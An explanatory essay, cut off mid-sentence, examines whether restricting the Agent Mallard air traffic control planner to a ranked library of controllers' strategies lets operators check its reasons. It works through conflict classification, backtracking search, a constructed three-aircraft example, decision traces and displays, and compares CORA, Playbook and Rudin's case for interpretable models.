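# Do ranked libraries of expert strategies make an automated planner's decisions transparent to its operators?

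## What a ranked strategy library is, and what checking a planner's reasons means

An automated planner is a computer program that works out a sequence of actions in advance and checks where it leads. Some planners can combine actions in any way that serves the goal. Others can act only through a ranked library, a fixed list of human experts' strategies that the planner tries in a set order of preference. The operator is the person who supervises the planner and answers for the result. One argument for restricting a planner to a ranked library is that an operator who already knows the strategies should be able to follow why the planner acted as it did, and to object when its reason is poor.

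Kent, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control*, make this argument for Agent Mallard, an air traffic control planner still in development. They write that restricting the planner to a ranked set of standard strategies makes its plans "inherently interpretable", and that operators can therefore "verify not just the outcome, but the strategic rationale behind every intervention". Checking the outcome means checking that the aircraft stay apart, which a good simulation can settle without explaining why the planner chose the plan. To check the rationale, the operator has to know the planner's reason and be able to judge it.

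### The controller's task

Air traffic providers divide the sky into blocks called sectors, and the operator of each sector is its controller. Controllers issue clearances, which are instructions to an aircraft, such as a new level or heading. According to the US glossary that 123ATC's *Air Traffic Clearance* reproduces, a pilot may depart from a clearance only in an emergency or after obtaining an amended one. Controllers give heights as flight levels, which are hundreds of feet on an altimeter set to a standard pressure. Flight level 250 is a reading of 25,000 feet, as 123ATC's *Flight Level* explains. Controllers also agree with neighbouring sectors on the point and level at which each aircraft will cross the boundary.

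Above all, controllers keep aircraft separated. NATS (2015), the UK's air traffic control provider, gives the minimum as five nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically, so one aircraft may fly directly above another if they are at least 1,000 feet apart. Aircraft move at up to 500 knots over the ground, and two meeting head-on at that speed would cover the five miles between them in 18 seconds. Controllers therefore act on conflicts, which are predicted cases of two aircraft coming closer than the minimum. NATS controllers have a tool that projects each flight 18 minutes ahead, but they decide what to do about a conflict themselves. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) reports that current tools flag possible conflicts and predict flight paths but suggest no action.

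A conflict usually has many safe answers. Carvell and colleagues give the example of two aircraft, BAW123 and AEU666, on conflicting paths. The controller can climb BAW123 to a level 1,000 feet below AEU666 and stop it there. If BAW123 needs to go higher, the controller can turn AEU666 to pass behind it, which leaves BAW123 free to climb. Kent and colleagues note that controllers usually give headings in steps of five degrees, and that an aircraft between 20,000 and 40,000 feet has some 20 levels open to it. With 72 headings and 20 levels, there are about 1,440 combinations for a single aircraft and about two million for a pair, even ignoring timing. Most of these would be silly and some would be dangerous, but many would be safe. Of the 400 ways to assign a level to each of two aircraft, 380 leave at least 1,000 feet between them, provided that they can reach those levels in time and without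 conflicting with other traffic. Because so many plans keep the aircraft apart, saying that a plan does so cannot explain why a planner picked it over the others.

### Planners, strategies and ranked libraries

The survey *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (2020) describes automated planning as the computing of sequences of actions towards a goal. A wedding seating plan will do as an everyday case. Suppose that a program has to seat eighty guests so that nobody sits beside a person they have quarrelled with. It starts from the arrangement that the hosts would like best, with families together, and finds Ruth next to Martin, which will not do. The hosts have given it a short list of remedies in order of preference:

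1. Swap one of the two with a neighbour at the same table.
2. Move one of them to another table.
3. Move both.

The program tries the swap and checks the whole room again. The swap has put Ruth beside a cousin she avoids, so the program undoes it and tries the next remedy, moving Martin to table four. It then finds no quarrels anywhere and stops.

Each remedy is a strategy, meaning a named, reusable pattern of action that anyone who has planned wedding seating would recognise. The list of remedies is the ranked library, and its order reflects the hosts' earlier judgement that a swap disturbs fewer people than a move. Reshuffling all eighty guests might have produced a seating plan that made them happier, but the program did not try this because it was not on the list. Mallard applies the same principle to aircraft, and its published library ranks a descent by one aircraft ahead of a climb.

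### Transparency, explainability and interpretability

Papers on air traffic control define transparency, explainability and interpretability differently. *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) divides transparency into explainability, which is how a system makes a decision, and interpretability, which is why it makes it. *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?* (Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues, 2025), which refers to air traffic control officers as ATCOs, uses "transparency" for how a system works and "explainability" for why it does one thing and not another. What the first paper calls explainability is therefore roughly what the second calls transparency. Fennedy and colleagues note that researchers often conflate the terms, and they give two examples of the difference. A conflict detector that displays the workings of its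 neural network is transparent, but no controller could understand the display. A detector that reports that flight paths will converge at 30,000 feet in five minutes, without revealing its method, gives an explanation but is not transparent.

A planner is transparent to its operator when the operator can find out how and why it reached a decision. It is explainable when someone or something can give an understandable account of the decision, by any means. It is interpretable when its own decision steps are readable, so that the steps themselves serve as the account. By these definitions, interpretability and outside explanation are both ways to make a planner transparent.

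The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) defines explainability more broadly than any of these. Its March 2024 concept paper on machine learning describes it as the capability to give people "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" about how an application produces its results, with suitable detail and at a suitable time. The definition includes detail and timing because different people need different things. EASA separates operational explainability, for end users such as pilots and controllers, from development explainability, for engineers, certifying authorities, maintenance staff and accident investigators. The second group wants to know the inner workings in depth, to find errors and trace causes. Controllers want information that helps them anticipate the system and understand its actions while traffic is moving. A record that satisfies an investigator with a week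 to read it can be useless to a controller with half a minute, so a claim that a planner is "interpretable" is incomplete unless it specifies for whom.

The 2024 paper covers only machine learning, so it doesn't apply to a planner that follows hand-written strategies. In June, EASA (2026) published a draft of the next issue, with comments due by 12 August. The draft extends the guidance to symbolic AI, the logic- and knowledge-based methods that include strategy libraries. In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) again said that the level of explanation should fit the safety and operational context. EASA had already noted in 2024 that some applicants were returning to knowledge-based methods because of aviation's safety standards, so Mallard's designers are probably not the only people who will want to make this argument to a regulator.

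### Readable decisions and explanations after the fact

A system is interpretable by construction when its designers intend its own decision steps to be readable, without a separate explanation. In the seating program, for example, anyone who asks why Martin is at table four can read the steps: Ruth was beside him, the swap failed because of the cousin, and the move passed. A post hoc explanation is one that a separate method produces after the decision. Carvell and colleagues describe a planner, Falcon, that would need one, at least if the controller wanted an answer in terms of tactics. Falcon represents each aircraft's path as a string of waypoints and levels, which an evolutionary algorithm repeatedly adjusts to search for safe, efficient paths. The resulting path may look exactly like the tactic "one aircraft descends below the other", but the algorithm did not use that tactic to produce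 it.

An operator needs explanations of either kind to be faithful, meaning that they state what actually determined the decision. A rough test is to ask what would have happened without the stated reason. If Martin would have stayed with his family had he not been beside Ruth, then "he was beside Ruth" is faithful. Suppose an uncle looks at the finished plan and says that Martin is at table four because it is near the door and Martin likes to leave early. This explanation fits the plan and may even be a good reason for sitting there, but it had nothing to do with the decision. Anyone who used it to predict where the program would put Martin next time would be misled.

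Observers can supply such accounts without explanation software. Procter and colleagues studied Falcon alongside Hawk, a program that follows expert rules and does not plan beyond its next clearance. They point out that controllers can still look back over Hawk's clearances and judge whether its behaviour is consistent with having a plan. That consistency is useful to know about, but a controller who concluded that Hawk turned an aircraft to prepare for a later descent would be attributing to it an intention it cannot have.

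A post hoc method may happen to identify the true cause of a decision, and readable steps may still not tell operators what they want to know. Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017) make the second point about their own field in *Explainable Planning*. They say that most planners' choices are transparent to the programmer, but that a person who asks for an explanation generally doesn't want the algorithm's steps put into plain English. "Because it got me closer to the goal" is true of nearly every step a planner takes, so it doesn't explain why the planner chose a particular one.

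### Four questions for checking a reason

Fox and colleagues list six questions that people ask planners. Several concern failures and replanning, and three concern a single decision: why the planner did that, why it didn't do something else, and why its choice is safer, cheaper or more efficient than the one the questioner had in mind. They suspect that people who ask the plain "why" often mean "why not something else", because they would have made a different choice. Their suspicion is supported by *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021), where 89.9% of the questions collected from users about plans were "why" questions that compared a decision with a stated or implied alternative.

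Those are requests for an explanation, however, and an operator who answers for the result has to go further and decide whether to accept it. To check a planner's reason, the operator must be able to answer four questions:

1. What prompted the action?
2. Does that condition actually hold?
3. Why this action and not another?
4. Is the reason good enough in this situation?

An operator can learn what prompted an action, and why the planner preferred it to the alternatives, only from a faithful explanation, because these are facts about the planner. Whether the condition holds depends on the traffic, and whether the reason is good enough is a matter of professional judgement. The planner's record can help with both questions, but the operator also needs some independent knowledge of the situation. The planner can therefore faithfully report a bad reason, or issue a sound clearance with a false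 explanation.

A planner may act because of a problem far removed from the action itself. Fox and colleagues describe a planner for an electricity network that reversed the current through a transformer early in the afternoon to keep the network within its thermal limits at the evening peak, when there would have been no room left to make the change. An operator who saw only the afternoon's action would not have known its purpose. Similarly, a clearance in a busy air traffic sector may prevent a conflict that an earlier clearance created, and the operator needs to know which two aircraft would conflict and when.

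Controllers can judge very quickly whether the condition holds, if given the chance. Procter and colleagues had controllers watch Hawk run a simulated sector while the display marked the aircraft that Hawk was treating as a risk. In one case Hawk was guarding against a faster aircraft catching up with a slower one. The controllers saw that the difference in speed was 12 knots, which they called "basically nothing". At that rate the faster aircraft gains one nautical mile every five minutes. The controllers could reject Hawk's reason because they understood what had prompted it.

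Questions about alternatives are harder to answer because operators cannot redo the planner's work. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) assumes that users have considerably less computing ability than the planner. Fox and colleagues conclude that a proper answer has to show that the plan would fail, or be no better, with the operator's alternative in it, by a measure the operator can understand. For a ranked library, a complete answer would explain what went wrong with each strategy ranked above the chosen one and why the strategies are ranked in that order. No record of a single decision can explain the ranking.

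Whether a reason is good enough depends on more than the separation minimum. NATS teaches its trainees to control so that aircraft will stay separated even if no further instruction reaches them, and, according to Carvell and colleagues, its instructors also grade planning and the keeping of agreements with neighbouring sectors. Suppose a planner descends an aircraft to avoid a real conflict, but the aircraft is due to leave the sector a few minutes later at a higher level. The conflict was the true reason and the descent is safe, yet a controller might still refuse it because a small turn would have solved the problem and kept the agreement with the next sector. Procter and colleagues found that the controllers they observed could understand a program's behaviour and accept that it was safe, but still not trust it because they did not consider it good controlling.

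## How Agent Mallard chooses a strategy and what it records

Like the seating program, Agent Mallard starts from an ideal plan and works down a ranked list of remedies when it finds a problem. But aircraft move, so a remedy for a conflict 13 minutes away can cause a new one 10 minutes away, and the planner has to simulate the whole sector again after every change.

Mallard is partly working software and partly a design. Kent and colleagues have built the structure that holds the plans, the link to a simulator, the code that detects and classifies conflicts, and strategies for common kinds of conflict. They have tried these on a few training scenarios with isolated conflicts. Carvell and colleagues, who test programs against the NATS training course, plan to test Mallard "when mature". The rest of this section therefore describes how its designers intend it to work.

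### Lanes and baseline plans

Mallard works only in systemised airspace, where aircraft follow fixed GPS-guided routes and controllers rarely need to give them headings. In Kent and colleagues' version, each route has a centreline and a lane 3.5 nautical miles out on either side, so the left and right lanes are seven miles apart. The navigation standard for these routes keeps an aircraft within one mile of its line. Two aircraft in opposite lanes can each stray a mile towards the other and still have the required five miles between them. An aircraft on the centreline is only 3.5 miles from either lane, so it must fly at a different level from any aircraft passing it in a lane.

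Lanes reduce the number of choices for a pair of aircraft from about two million, when controllers can use any heading, to 3,600. Each aircraft has three lines to fly along and 20 levels, which gives it 60 combinations. Lanes also make an aircraft that loses radio contact easier to predict, because it follows its lane to the next fixed point on the route. An aircraft flying on a heading may continue out of the sector or into other traffic.

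The planner takes in the position, speed and flight plan of every aircraft in the sector or expected there within 15 minutes. It then gives each aircraft a baseline plan, the most efficient flight it could make if there were no other traffic. Under this plan, the aircraft joins its route, climbs to its preferred level, stays there as long as it can, and descends just in time to leave the sector at the agreed level.

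Each plan is a chain of what Kent and colleagues call planned actions, and each planned action has three parts:

*P* = ⟨trigger condition, action, completion condition⟩

For example, the trigger might be that two aircraft have passed each other, the action an instruction to rejoin the route, and the completion condition that the aircraft is back on its centreline. Triggers usually refer to aircraft positions, not clock times. If a headwind makes the aircraft pass each other two minutes late, the instruction to rejoin goes out two minutes later and still serves its purpose.

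A manoeuvre is a series of planned actions that carries out one strategy. Manoeuvres make up an aircraft's flight plan, and the flight plans of all the aircraft make up the airspace plan. Because of this nesting, anyone can trace a single clearance back to the strategy it belongs to.

### Simulating the next hour

Mallard tests the airspace plan in BluebirdDT, a simulator that its developers call a digital twin because it reproduces real airspace from operational data. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) describes the simulator, which covers the airspace that the London control centre manages. BluebirdDT uses records of past flights to model how aircraft climb, descend and change speed, so two aircraft of the same type can climb at different rates, as they do in reality.

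The planner simulates up to an hour ahead. It runs the plan under normal conditions, then with different winds and with pilots who respond late. It also simulates a loss of radio contact with every aircraft in the sector, with each continuing along its lane for 15 minutes without further instructions. If any two aircraft come closer than the minimum separation in any of these runs, the planner treats it as a conflict.

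The radio test lets a program check a plan against the NATS training rule about aircraft that receive no further instructions. A plan can fail this test even if its intended paths are safe. Suppose two aircraft will meet head-on in 13 minutes, and the plan is to move them into separate lanes at minute 10. The aircraft never come close if both receive their instructions, but if the radio fails at minute 5, they stay on the same line and meet. Mallard would reject this plan and look for one that separates them sooner.

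### Classifying the conflict

When the simulation finds several conflicts, Mallard starts with the earliest, since fixing it may remove or alter the later ones. It treats every conflict as a problem between two aircraft and classifies it by what they will be doing at their closest point:

- **Vertical state:** both level, one level and one climbing, one level and one descending, or one climbing and one descending.
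- **Heading:** head-on, crossing or parallel.
- **Speed:** similar, first aircraft faster, or second aircraft faster.

Four vertical states, three headings and three speed relations give 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 classes. For example, when one aircraft is catching up with another at the same level, the class is "both level, parallel, first aircraft faster". None of the labels clearly fits two aircraft that are both climbing, and Kent and colleagues do not explain how Mallard would classify them.

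### The ranked list

According to Kent and colleagues, Mallard has a separate ranked list of strategies for each class. They do not print these lists. They print one general table instead:

| Priority | Strategy | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lateral separation (same side) | Two aircraft meeting head-on at one level both move to the same side of their route |
| 2 | Level change (descent) | One aircraft descends below the level of the conflict |
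| 3 | Level change (climb) | One aircraft climbs above that level, if the lower one is not available |
| 4 | Exchange levels | The aircraft move apart sideways, pass through each other's levels, and rejoin their routes |
| 5 | Match speed and trail | Both aircraft fly at set speeds, one behind the other on the same track |
| 6 | Additional strategies | Further strategies or variants, without names |

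In the first row, "same side" means the same side from each pilot's point of view. For example, if two aircraft flying towards each other both move to their own left, they end up on opposite sides of the centreline, seven miles apart.

The general table cannot substitute for all 36 lists. Kent and colleagues write that when one aircraft is catching up with another, the planner prioritises speed control or a temporary lane change, but speed control is fifth in the table. For head-on conflicts, they mention vertical separation before a lane change, but the lane change is first in the table. They may not have meant that word order as a ranking. Either way, a controller who had only the published paper could name the strategies but could not confidently predict which one Mallard would try first. The order is also not final, and reviews by controllers have already led to some changes.

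### Changing only the part of the plan at fault

Before applying a strategy, Mallard traces the conflict back to the planned actions directly responsible for it. Suppose an aircraft's plan is to follow the centreline at flight level 350 and later descend to its exit level, but it would meet another aircraft head-on before the descent. The actions in force at that moment are "follow the centreline" and "hold level 350", so Mallard may change those and leaves the later descent alone.

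It then inserts the new manoeuvre. If the strategy is lateral separation, the planner replaces "follow the centreline" with three actions: move to the left lane, stay there until the two aircraft have passed, and rejoin the route. The aircraft still holds level 350 throughout and descends when originally planned. Kent and colleagues treat lateral and vertical movement as independent so that the planner can change one without changing the other. Anyone reading the plan afterwards can therefore attribute any difference from the baseline to a conflict.

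A further rule stops the planner from looping between fixes that undo each other. Once a fix has moved an aircraft along one axis, later fixes may move it further in the same direction but may not reverse the move until the original danger has passed. For example, if Mallard has sent an aircraft left to avoid one conflict, it cannot send that aircraft right to avoid another, because doing so could bring back the first. It can still change the aircraft's level.

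### How the search proceeds

Splicing in a manoeuvre may solve one conflict and create another, so Mallard uses a backtracking search, which means that it tries options in order, follows each as far as it is allowed to, and undoes it if it fails. The printed algorithm comes down to five steps:

1. Simulate the airspace plan. If it contains no conflicts, accept it and stop.
2. If the plan already contains three fixes, abandon it and go back to the previous one.
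3. Otherwise, take the earliest conflict, fetch the ranked strategies for its class, and remove any that would reverse an earlier move.
4. Apply the first remaining strategy and return to step 1 with the changed plan.
5. If that leads to no safe plan, undo the strategy and try the next one.

Kent and colleagues chose the limit of three fixes during testing and say it could be higher. The limit applies to the whole sector, not to each conflict. If the starting plan contained four unrelated conflicts that each needed a separate fix, the search would fail even if every fix were easy.

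The limit keeps the number of simulations finite. In the worst case, with five strategies for every conflict and none ruled out, the planner simulates the starting plan, five plans with one fix, 25 with two and 125 with three:

1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156 simulated plans

The 125 plans with three fixes count towards the total because the algorithm simulates each plan before it checks the limit. Most searches should be much shorter. If the first strategy always works and creates no new conflicts, resolving two conflicts takes only three simulations.

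Kent and colleagues report no running times, but the simulator speeds reported by Pepper and colleagues allow a rough estimate. The simulator runs at about 50 times real speed for a single sector and up to 200 times for the simplest scenarios, so an hour of traffic would take between 18 and 72 seconds to simulate. Simulating an hour for each of 156 plans, one after another, would take between about 47 minutes and three hours. Mallard would also need more than one run of each plan, because it has to vary the wind and the pilots' responses and test the loss of radio contact. Mallard may use a lighter simulation, and Kent and colleagues suggest testing several strategies at once on separate processor cores. But they want the whole cycle to repeat every few seconds, and at the published speeds, simulating an hour of traffic for even one plan would take longer than that.

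Mallard stops at the first safe plan it finds, and it has a good reason to, because simulating plans takes computing time. Kent and colleagues accept that the planner will sometimes miss a better plan. In their example, it accepts a sideways move that resolves a head-on conflict, although a strategy lower on the list might have given a slightly shorter path.

If the search runs out of options, Mallard looks for an unoccupied level for each of the two aircraft, sends them there at once, and alerts the controller. Kent and colleagues count any use of this fallback in their tests as a failure.

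### A constructed example

The search order can affect more than the length of a path. Suppose aircraft A and B are flying towards each other on the same route at flight level 350, 195 miles apart and each at 450 knots. They close 15 miles a minute, so they will meet in 13 minutes. Aircraft C is flying towards A at the same level and speed, from 150 miles ahead, on a parallel route seven miles to A's left. A and C will pass safely at minute 10, so the only conflict in the baseline plans is between A and B.

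Mallard classifies this conflict as both level, head-on and similar speed. If it follows the order of the general table, the search could go like this:

1. It simulates the baseline plans and finds that A and B meet at minute 13.
2. It tries strategy 1 on A and B. Each moves 3.5 miles to its own left, which puts seven miles between them. But A is now halfway to C's route, and at minute 10 it passes C at a distance of 3.5 miles. The two are less than five miles apart for about half a minute.
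3. It tries strategy 1 on A and C. Moving C to its own left would put it in the lane that A now occupies. A cannot go back to the right, because that would reverse its first move. Suppose that C cannot move right by itself either, because it would be too close to the edge of the sector. No sideways fix passes.
4. It tries strategy 2 on A and C. C descends to flight level 340, which is 1,000 feet below A. The simulation finds no more conflicts, and Mallard accepts the plan.

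The accepted plan is safe, but it moves three aircraft to solve a conflict between two. It would have been simpler to descend B to flight level 340 and leave A and C alone. B would have passed 1,000 feet beneath A, and C would have stayed seven miles from both. This plan is strategy 2, the next on the list, applied to the original conflict. Mallard never simulates it because the algorithm follows strategy 1 through all its consequences before trying strategy 2, and here it finds a safe plan before reaching strategy 2.

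Real route designers would probably keep the lanes of neighbouring routes further apart than this. The layout makes the arithmetic easy, but the same thing could happen whenever a highly ranked strategy creates a second conflict that another strategy can solve.

Kent and colleagues expect the first safe plan found to be typically one of those with the fewest fixes, but they say this is not guaranteed. Korf (1985), in *Depth-First Iterative-Deepening*, notes that depth-first searches in general do not always find an optimal path. He analyses iterative deepening, which repeats the search with a gradually rising depth limit. In Mallard, this method would try all one-fix plans before any two-fix plans, and all two-fix plans before any three-fix plans. In the example, it would find B's descent on the third simulation, one simulation earlier than the printed algorithm finds its three-aircraft plan.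 In the worst case, it would need 6 + 31 + 156 = 193 simulations if it stored no results between rounds, about a quarter more than the present search.

Iterative deepening would also change how Mallard uses the ranking. At present, a strategy's rank takes priority over the number of aircraft that have to move, so Mallard chooses a sideways move with complications over a descent without any. With iterative deepening, it would choose the plan with the fewest fixes and use the ranking only to break ties. Kent and colleagues justify the existing order partly by controllers' preference for simple plans, but in this example that preference would favour descending B.

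### The decision trace

Mallard keeps a record of these choices, which Kent and colleagues call the conflict resolution history. For each conflict, it links the class to the strategy that the planner selected and to the changes that it made to the plan. The trace for the example would look something like this:

| Conflict | Class | Strategy | Change to the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B, minute 13 | Both level, head-on, similar speed | Lateral separation (same side) | A and B use their left lanes until they have passed |
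| A and C, minute 10 | Both level, head-on, similar speed | Level change (descent) | C descends to flight level 340 |

In the plan, every action also belongs to a manoeuvre and has its own trigger, so a controller who wanted to know about the instruction to C could find the condition that triggered it, the descent it was part of, and the conflict with A that the descent was meant to prevent. Falcon's flight paths don't contain these links.

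However, the controller needs both rows to understand why C descends. The second row gives a true reason, that C and A would otherwise pass too close at minute 10, but this conflict exists only because Mallard had already moved A out of B's way. The conflict between A and C comes first in time but second in the trace, so somebody looking only at the next instruction due could easily think it was there from the start. The controller can work out the connection from the trace, but Kent and colleagues do not list rejected strategies among its contents, so it may not show what else the planner tried.

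### Two displays

Kent and colleagues have built prototypes of two displays, one for studying Mallard's decisions and one for working with it. The detailed display is for training and for review after a session. It has three parts:

- a view of the whole sector, with the baseline plans and any manoeuvres that Mallard has spliced in;
- an inspector that shows the chain of conditions and actions for a chosen aircraft;
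- the conflict resolution history, which a controller can replay step by step.

Controllers can also use the prototype to check that a conflict is real. In one example, the display highlights two aircraft whose plans become unsafe in about 13 minutes, showing their positions on the radar screen and their levels in a panel below. The controller can drag a marker along the timeline and watch one aircraft descend through the other's level while the two are too close horizontally. This lets the controller check the prediction against the traffic instead of just trusting the label "conflict", although the predicted paths still come from Mallard's own simulator.

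Kent and colleagues expect instructors to use the replay to examine chains of conflicts and judge whether Mallard chose as an expert would. An instructor who replayed the constructed example after the session could see that the first sideways move led to C's descent, and would have time to consider whether a descent by B would have been better.

The display for live use is deliberately minimal. It shows the path Mallard proposes for each aircraft and marks where instructions will be due. It also lists clearances ready for the controller to review and issue, alerts the controller to conflicts, and suggests solutions. Kent and colleagues describe it as a display of intent rather than reasoning. In the example, the controller would see that A and B were going to change lanes and that C was going to descend. The class of each conflict and how the planner had arrived at its strategies would appear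 only if the controller asked for the detailed view.

Kent and colleagues leave this out because a controller with a busy sector has little time to read about the planner's choices, and they think the full detail would be an unnecessary burden in routine work. That is sensible, but the omission qualifies their claim that operators can verify the rationale behind every intervention. With the minimal display, controllers can check that the proposed paths keep aircraft apart and meet the agreements with neighbouring sectors. They can often recognise a tactic from the paths alone, as they could with Falcon's. To check Mallard's recorded reason, they would have to suspect a problem, or at least be curious, and have time to open the other display before the clearance was due.

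Kent and colleagues have not yet tested either display with controllers. They leave open how much information the displays should show in live use and what should happen when a controller overrides one of Mallard's suggestions. They propose user studies to measure performance, trust and workload.

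## The case that expert strategies let operators check the reasons

Both of Mallard's displays are still untested, but the argument for ranked libraries depends on what operators already know rather than on a particular display. A qualified controller has spent years descending one aircraft below another or slowing the one behind, and can say when each is a good idea. Supporters argue that if a planner can act only through these tactics, it needs to report only the conflict and the tactic, because the controller's training is enough to work out the reasons for it.

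### A vocabulary that operators already have

Suppose a controller asks why an aircraft is about to turn. An optimiser might accurately report that this path scored 41.7 and the next best scored 42.3, where lower is better. The controller can do almost nothing with that. A planner with a strategy library could report that two named aircraft will meet head-on in 13 minutes and that it is moving them into separate lanes. The controller can find both aircraft on the radar screen and knows from experience what can go wrong with a lane change.

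The vocabulary is also short. Any controller could learn the five named strategies in Mallard's general table in minutes. The rankings would take longer, because 36 conflict classes with five strategies each would make 180 list positions. Controllers don't need to memorise the rankings to understand a decision Mallard has already made, but they would need to know the relevant ranking to predict its next decision. Kent and colleagues plan to extend the library, and each addition will make it a little harder to learn.

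Miller and Parasuraman (2007), in *Designing for flexible interaction between humans and automation*, proposed a shared vocabulary of this kind for people who supervise machines. They based it on a sports team's playbook and built a prototype for planning drone missions. They argued that the supervisor and the machine need a common model of the tasks, arranged in levels, so that the supervisor can choose the level at which to delegate.

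*Trust and Delegation* (Miller, 2014) illustrates the benefit with the Hail Mary, an American football play in which several players run far down the field and the quarterback throws a long pass to one of them. A team can run the play in many ways, but everyone can tell whether an attempt was a Hail Mary. A running play is not one, even if it gains more ground. The supervisor can therefore use the name as a standard for judging what the subordinate did. If the result is wrong, the supervisor can ask whether the subordinate misheard the instruction, understood the term differently or was incapable of doing it.

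In Playbook, however, the operator calls the play and so knows its purpose, whereas Mallard chooses the strategy itself and the controller has to infer the purpose from the choice. The experiments on Playbook studied operators who chose the plays themselves. *A Flexible Delegation-Type Interface Enhances System Performance in Human Supervision* (2005) reports that a flexible delegation interface improved performance in *RoboFlag*, a simulated game of capture the flag in which people supervised up to eight robots through plays, manual control or both. This is encouraging, but it does not establish that people would notice a machine choosing the wrong play.

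Miller also warns that named plays depend on unstated assumptions. A football player, for example, doesn't need to be told not to shoot an opponent. Similarly, a controller who hears a colleague propose a descent will assume that the colleague has considered the next sector, the weather and the pilot's workload, but an automated planner can use the same term after checking much less.

Even so, operators need some shorthand. Miller (2014), in *Delegation and transparency*, argues that an automated system cannot save people work if they have to follow everything it does and why. Veyrié and Kebir (2026), in *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control*, designed an interface with concise cues about the system's reasons and held workshops with expert controllers that covered, among other questions, how selective its explanations should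 be. A strategy's name is about as short as such a cue can be.

### Earlier tools for controllers

Designers of air traffic control tools have used familiar strategies before. *A knowledge‐based conflict resolution tool for en‐route air traffic controllers* describes a program that stores controllers' knowledge, taken from published research, in a decision tree. It offers eight kinds of separation strategy for a conflict between two aircraft.

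CORA, the COnflict Resolution Assistant, was a larger project by EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic management organisation. It suggested changes of heading, level or speed, which every controller would recognise. But it chose among them differently, as *CORA* (Flynn and Kauppinen, 2003) describes. For each kind of change, it found the smallest one that the aircraft could fly and that would resolve the conflict, then built a set of alternatives around it. It ranked these by a calculated quality index, for which the designers were considering factors such as path length, the number of clearances and the coordination required. A controller would therefore have understood a suggestion such as "turn left", but it would have ranked first because of its score. CORA is a precedent for Mallard's vocabulary, but not for its fixed order of preference.

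EUROCONTROL's *COnflict Resolution Assistant Human Factors Lab experiments* (2003) describes a trial with ten controllers, who had 18.7 years of experience on average. They watched prearranged traffic, with one conflict in each scenario, and could not intervene. EUROCONTROL compared three designs:

| Design | What the controller saw | Preferred by |
|---|---|---|
| User-driven | Several solutions, if the controller asked for them | 3 |
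| Collaborative | A signal that solutions were available, then several solutions on request | 7 |
| Automatic | One solution, which the system would carry out unless the controller rejected it in time | 0 |

These preferences count against a planner that proposes only the first safe plan it finds. Supporters could fairly reply that the automatic design also acted without the controller's approval, whereas Mallard's proposed live display would leave the controller to review and issue each clearance. The trial cannot separate the two explanations. It was also small, and the controllers' ratings of how well they could cooperate with the system did not differ significantly between designs. EUROCONTROL listed politically motivated preferences and experimenter bias among the possible reasons.

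The trial also compared a fixed order, by type of manoeuvre, with an order based on the quality index. Controllers favoured the fixed order for the user-driven design and the index order for the collaborative design, and most preferred the collaborative design overall. This gives little support to a fixed order, although CORA's fixed order only grouped the options by type and was not based on experts' preferences.

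### Reading the reason from the planner's own steps

A familiar explanation is no use if it is false. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that the way to avoid false explanations is to build models that people can read in the first place. She is writing about classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories, for example by predicting whether someone released from prison will be arrested again. She calls a model a black box if it is secret or too complicated for anyone to follow.

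Rudin objects to post hoc explanations mainly because they usually come from a second model built to imitate the original. The second model cannot match the original everywhere, because if it did, people could use it instead. If it agrees with the original in 90% of cases, its explanations are wrong in the other 10%, and the user does not know which ones.

Even an explanation that closely matches a model's predictions can misstate how the model made them. In Rudin's example, a model predicts arrests from age and criminal history. Both are correlated with race in her data, so a second model could use race to reproduce most of the predictions. Someone who used the second model to explain the first would wrongly conclude that a person was predicted to be arrested because they were black, although the original model never used race.

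When Mallard's search keeps a lateral separation manoeuvre, the decision trace names the strategy that the planner actually used to change the plan. Without the conflict that prompted this change, there would have been no reason to make it. The trace may be incomplete, and a programming error could make it wrong, but it doesn't come from a second model that imitates the planner and that engineers would have to keep consistent with it.

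The US Army training game *Full Spectrum Command* used a similar method two decades earlier. An officer commands about 120 simulated soldiers, and a program breaks the officer's orders into smaller tasks. An order to clear a building becomes one task to secure the perimeter and another to assault the building, and the program then divides the assault by floor and room. Van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso (2004) explain in *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior* that the program logs these tasks as it assigns them. After the mission, the officer can replay the action, click on a soldier and choose a question about what the soldier's platoon is doing. The program answers by filling in a prepared sentence from the log. It might report that the first squad is securing the perimeter while the second waits to begin the assault.

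These answers are faithful because the logged tasks are the ones that directed the soldiers. However, the program could not explain why a platoon should secure the perimeter before it assaults the building, because its designers had given it the order of the steps without the reasons. Mallard's rankings also lack reasons. Supporters would expect a qualified controller to supply them from experience, just as an experienced infantry officer would know the purpose of the perimeter. A trainee might not know the reasons, so the argument for ranked libraries is stronger for experts than for people still learning the job.

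### What carries over from classifiers to planners

Rudin also denies that interpretable models have to be less accurate. Her main example is a list of rules that an algorithm called CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists) learned from criminal records in Broward County, Florida. It predicts whether a person will be arrested within two years:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
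2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

According to Rudin, this list is as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use and that needs more than 130 pieces of information. Similarly, she reports that algorithms for predicting failures in New York's electricity grid differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Her team gained more by reading the results to find and correct mistakes in the data.

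She says that a trade-off is not inevitable and is often absent when the data are structured and the features meaningful. She does not claim that interpretable models are always as good. She allows that some high-stakes application might need a black box, although she had not encountered one. She accepts that interpretable models can take considerable effort and expertise to build, but thinks this costs less than a flawed model.

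The evidence on accuracy does not carry over to planners. CORELS looks for the list that minimises

*fraction of past cases misclassified* + λ × *number of rules*

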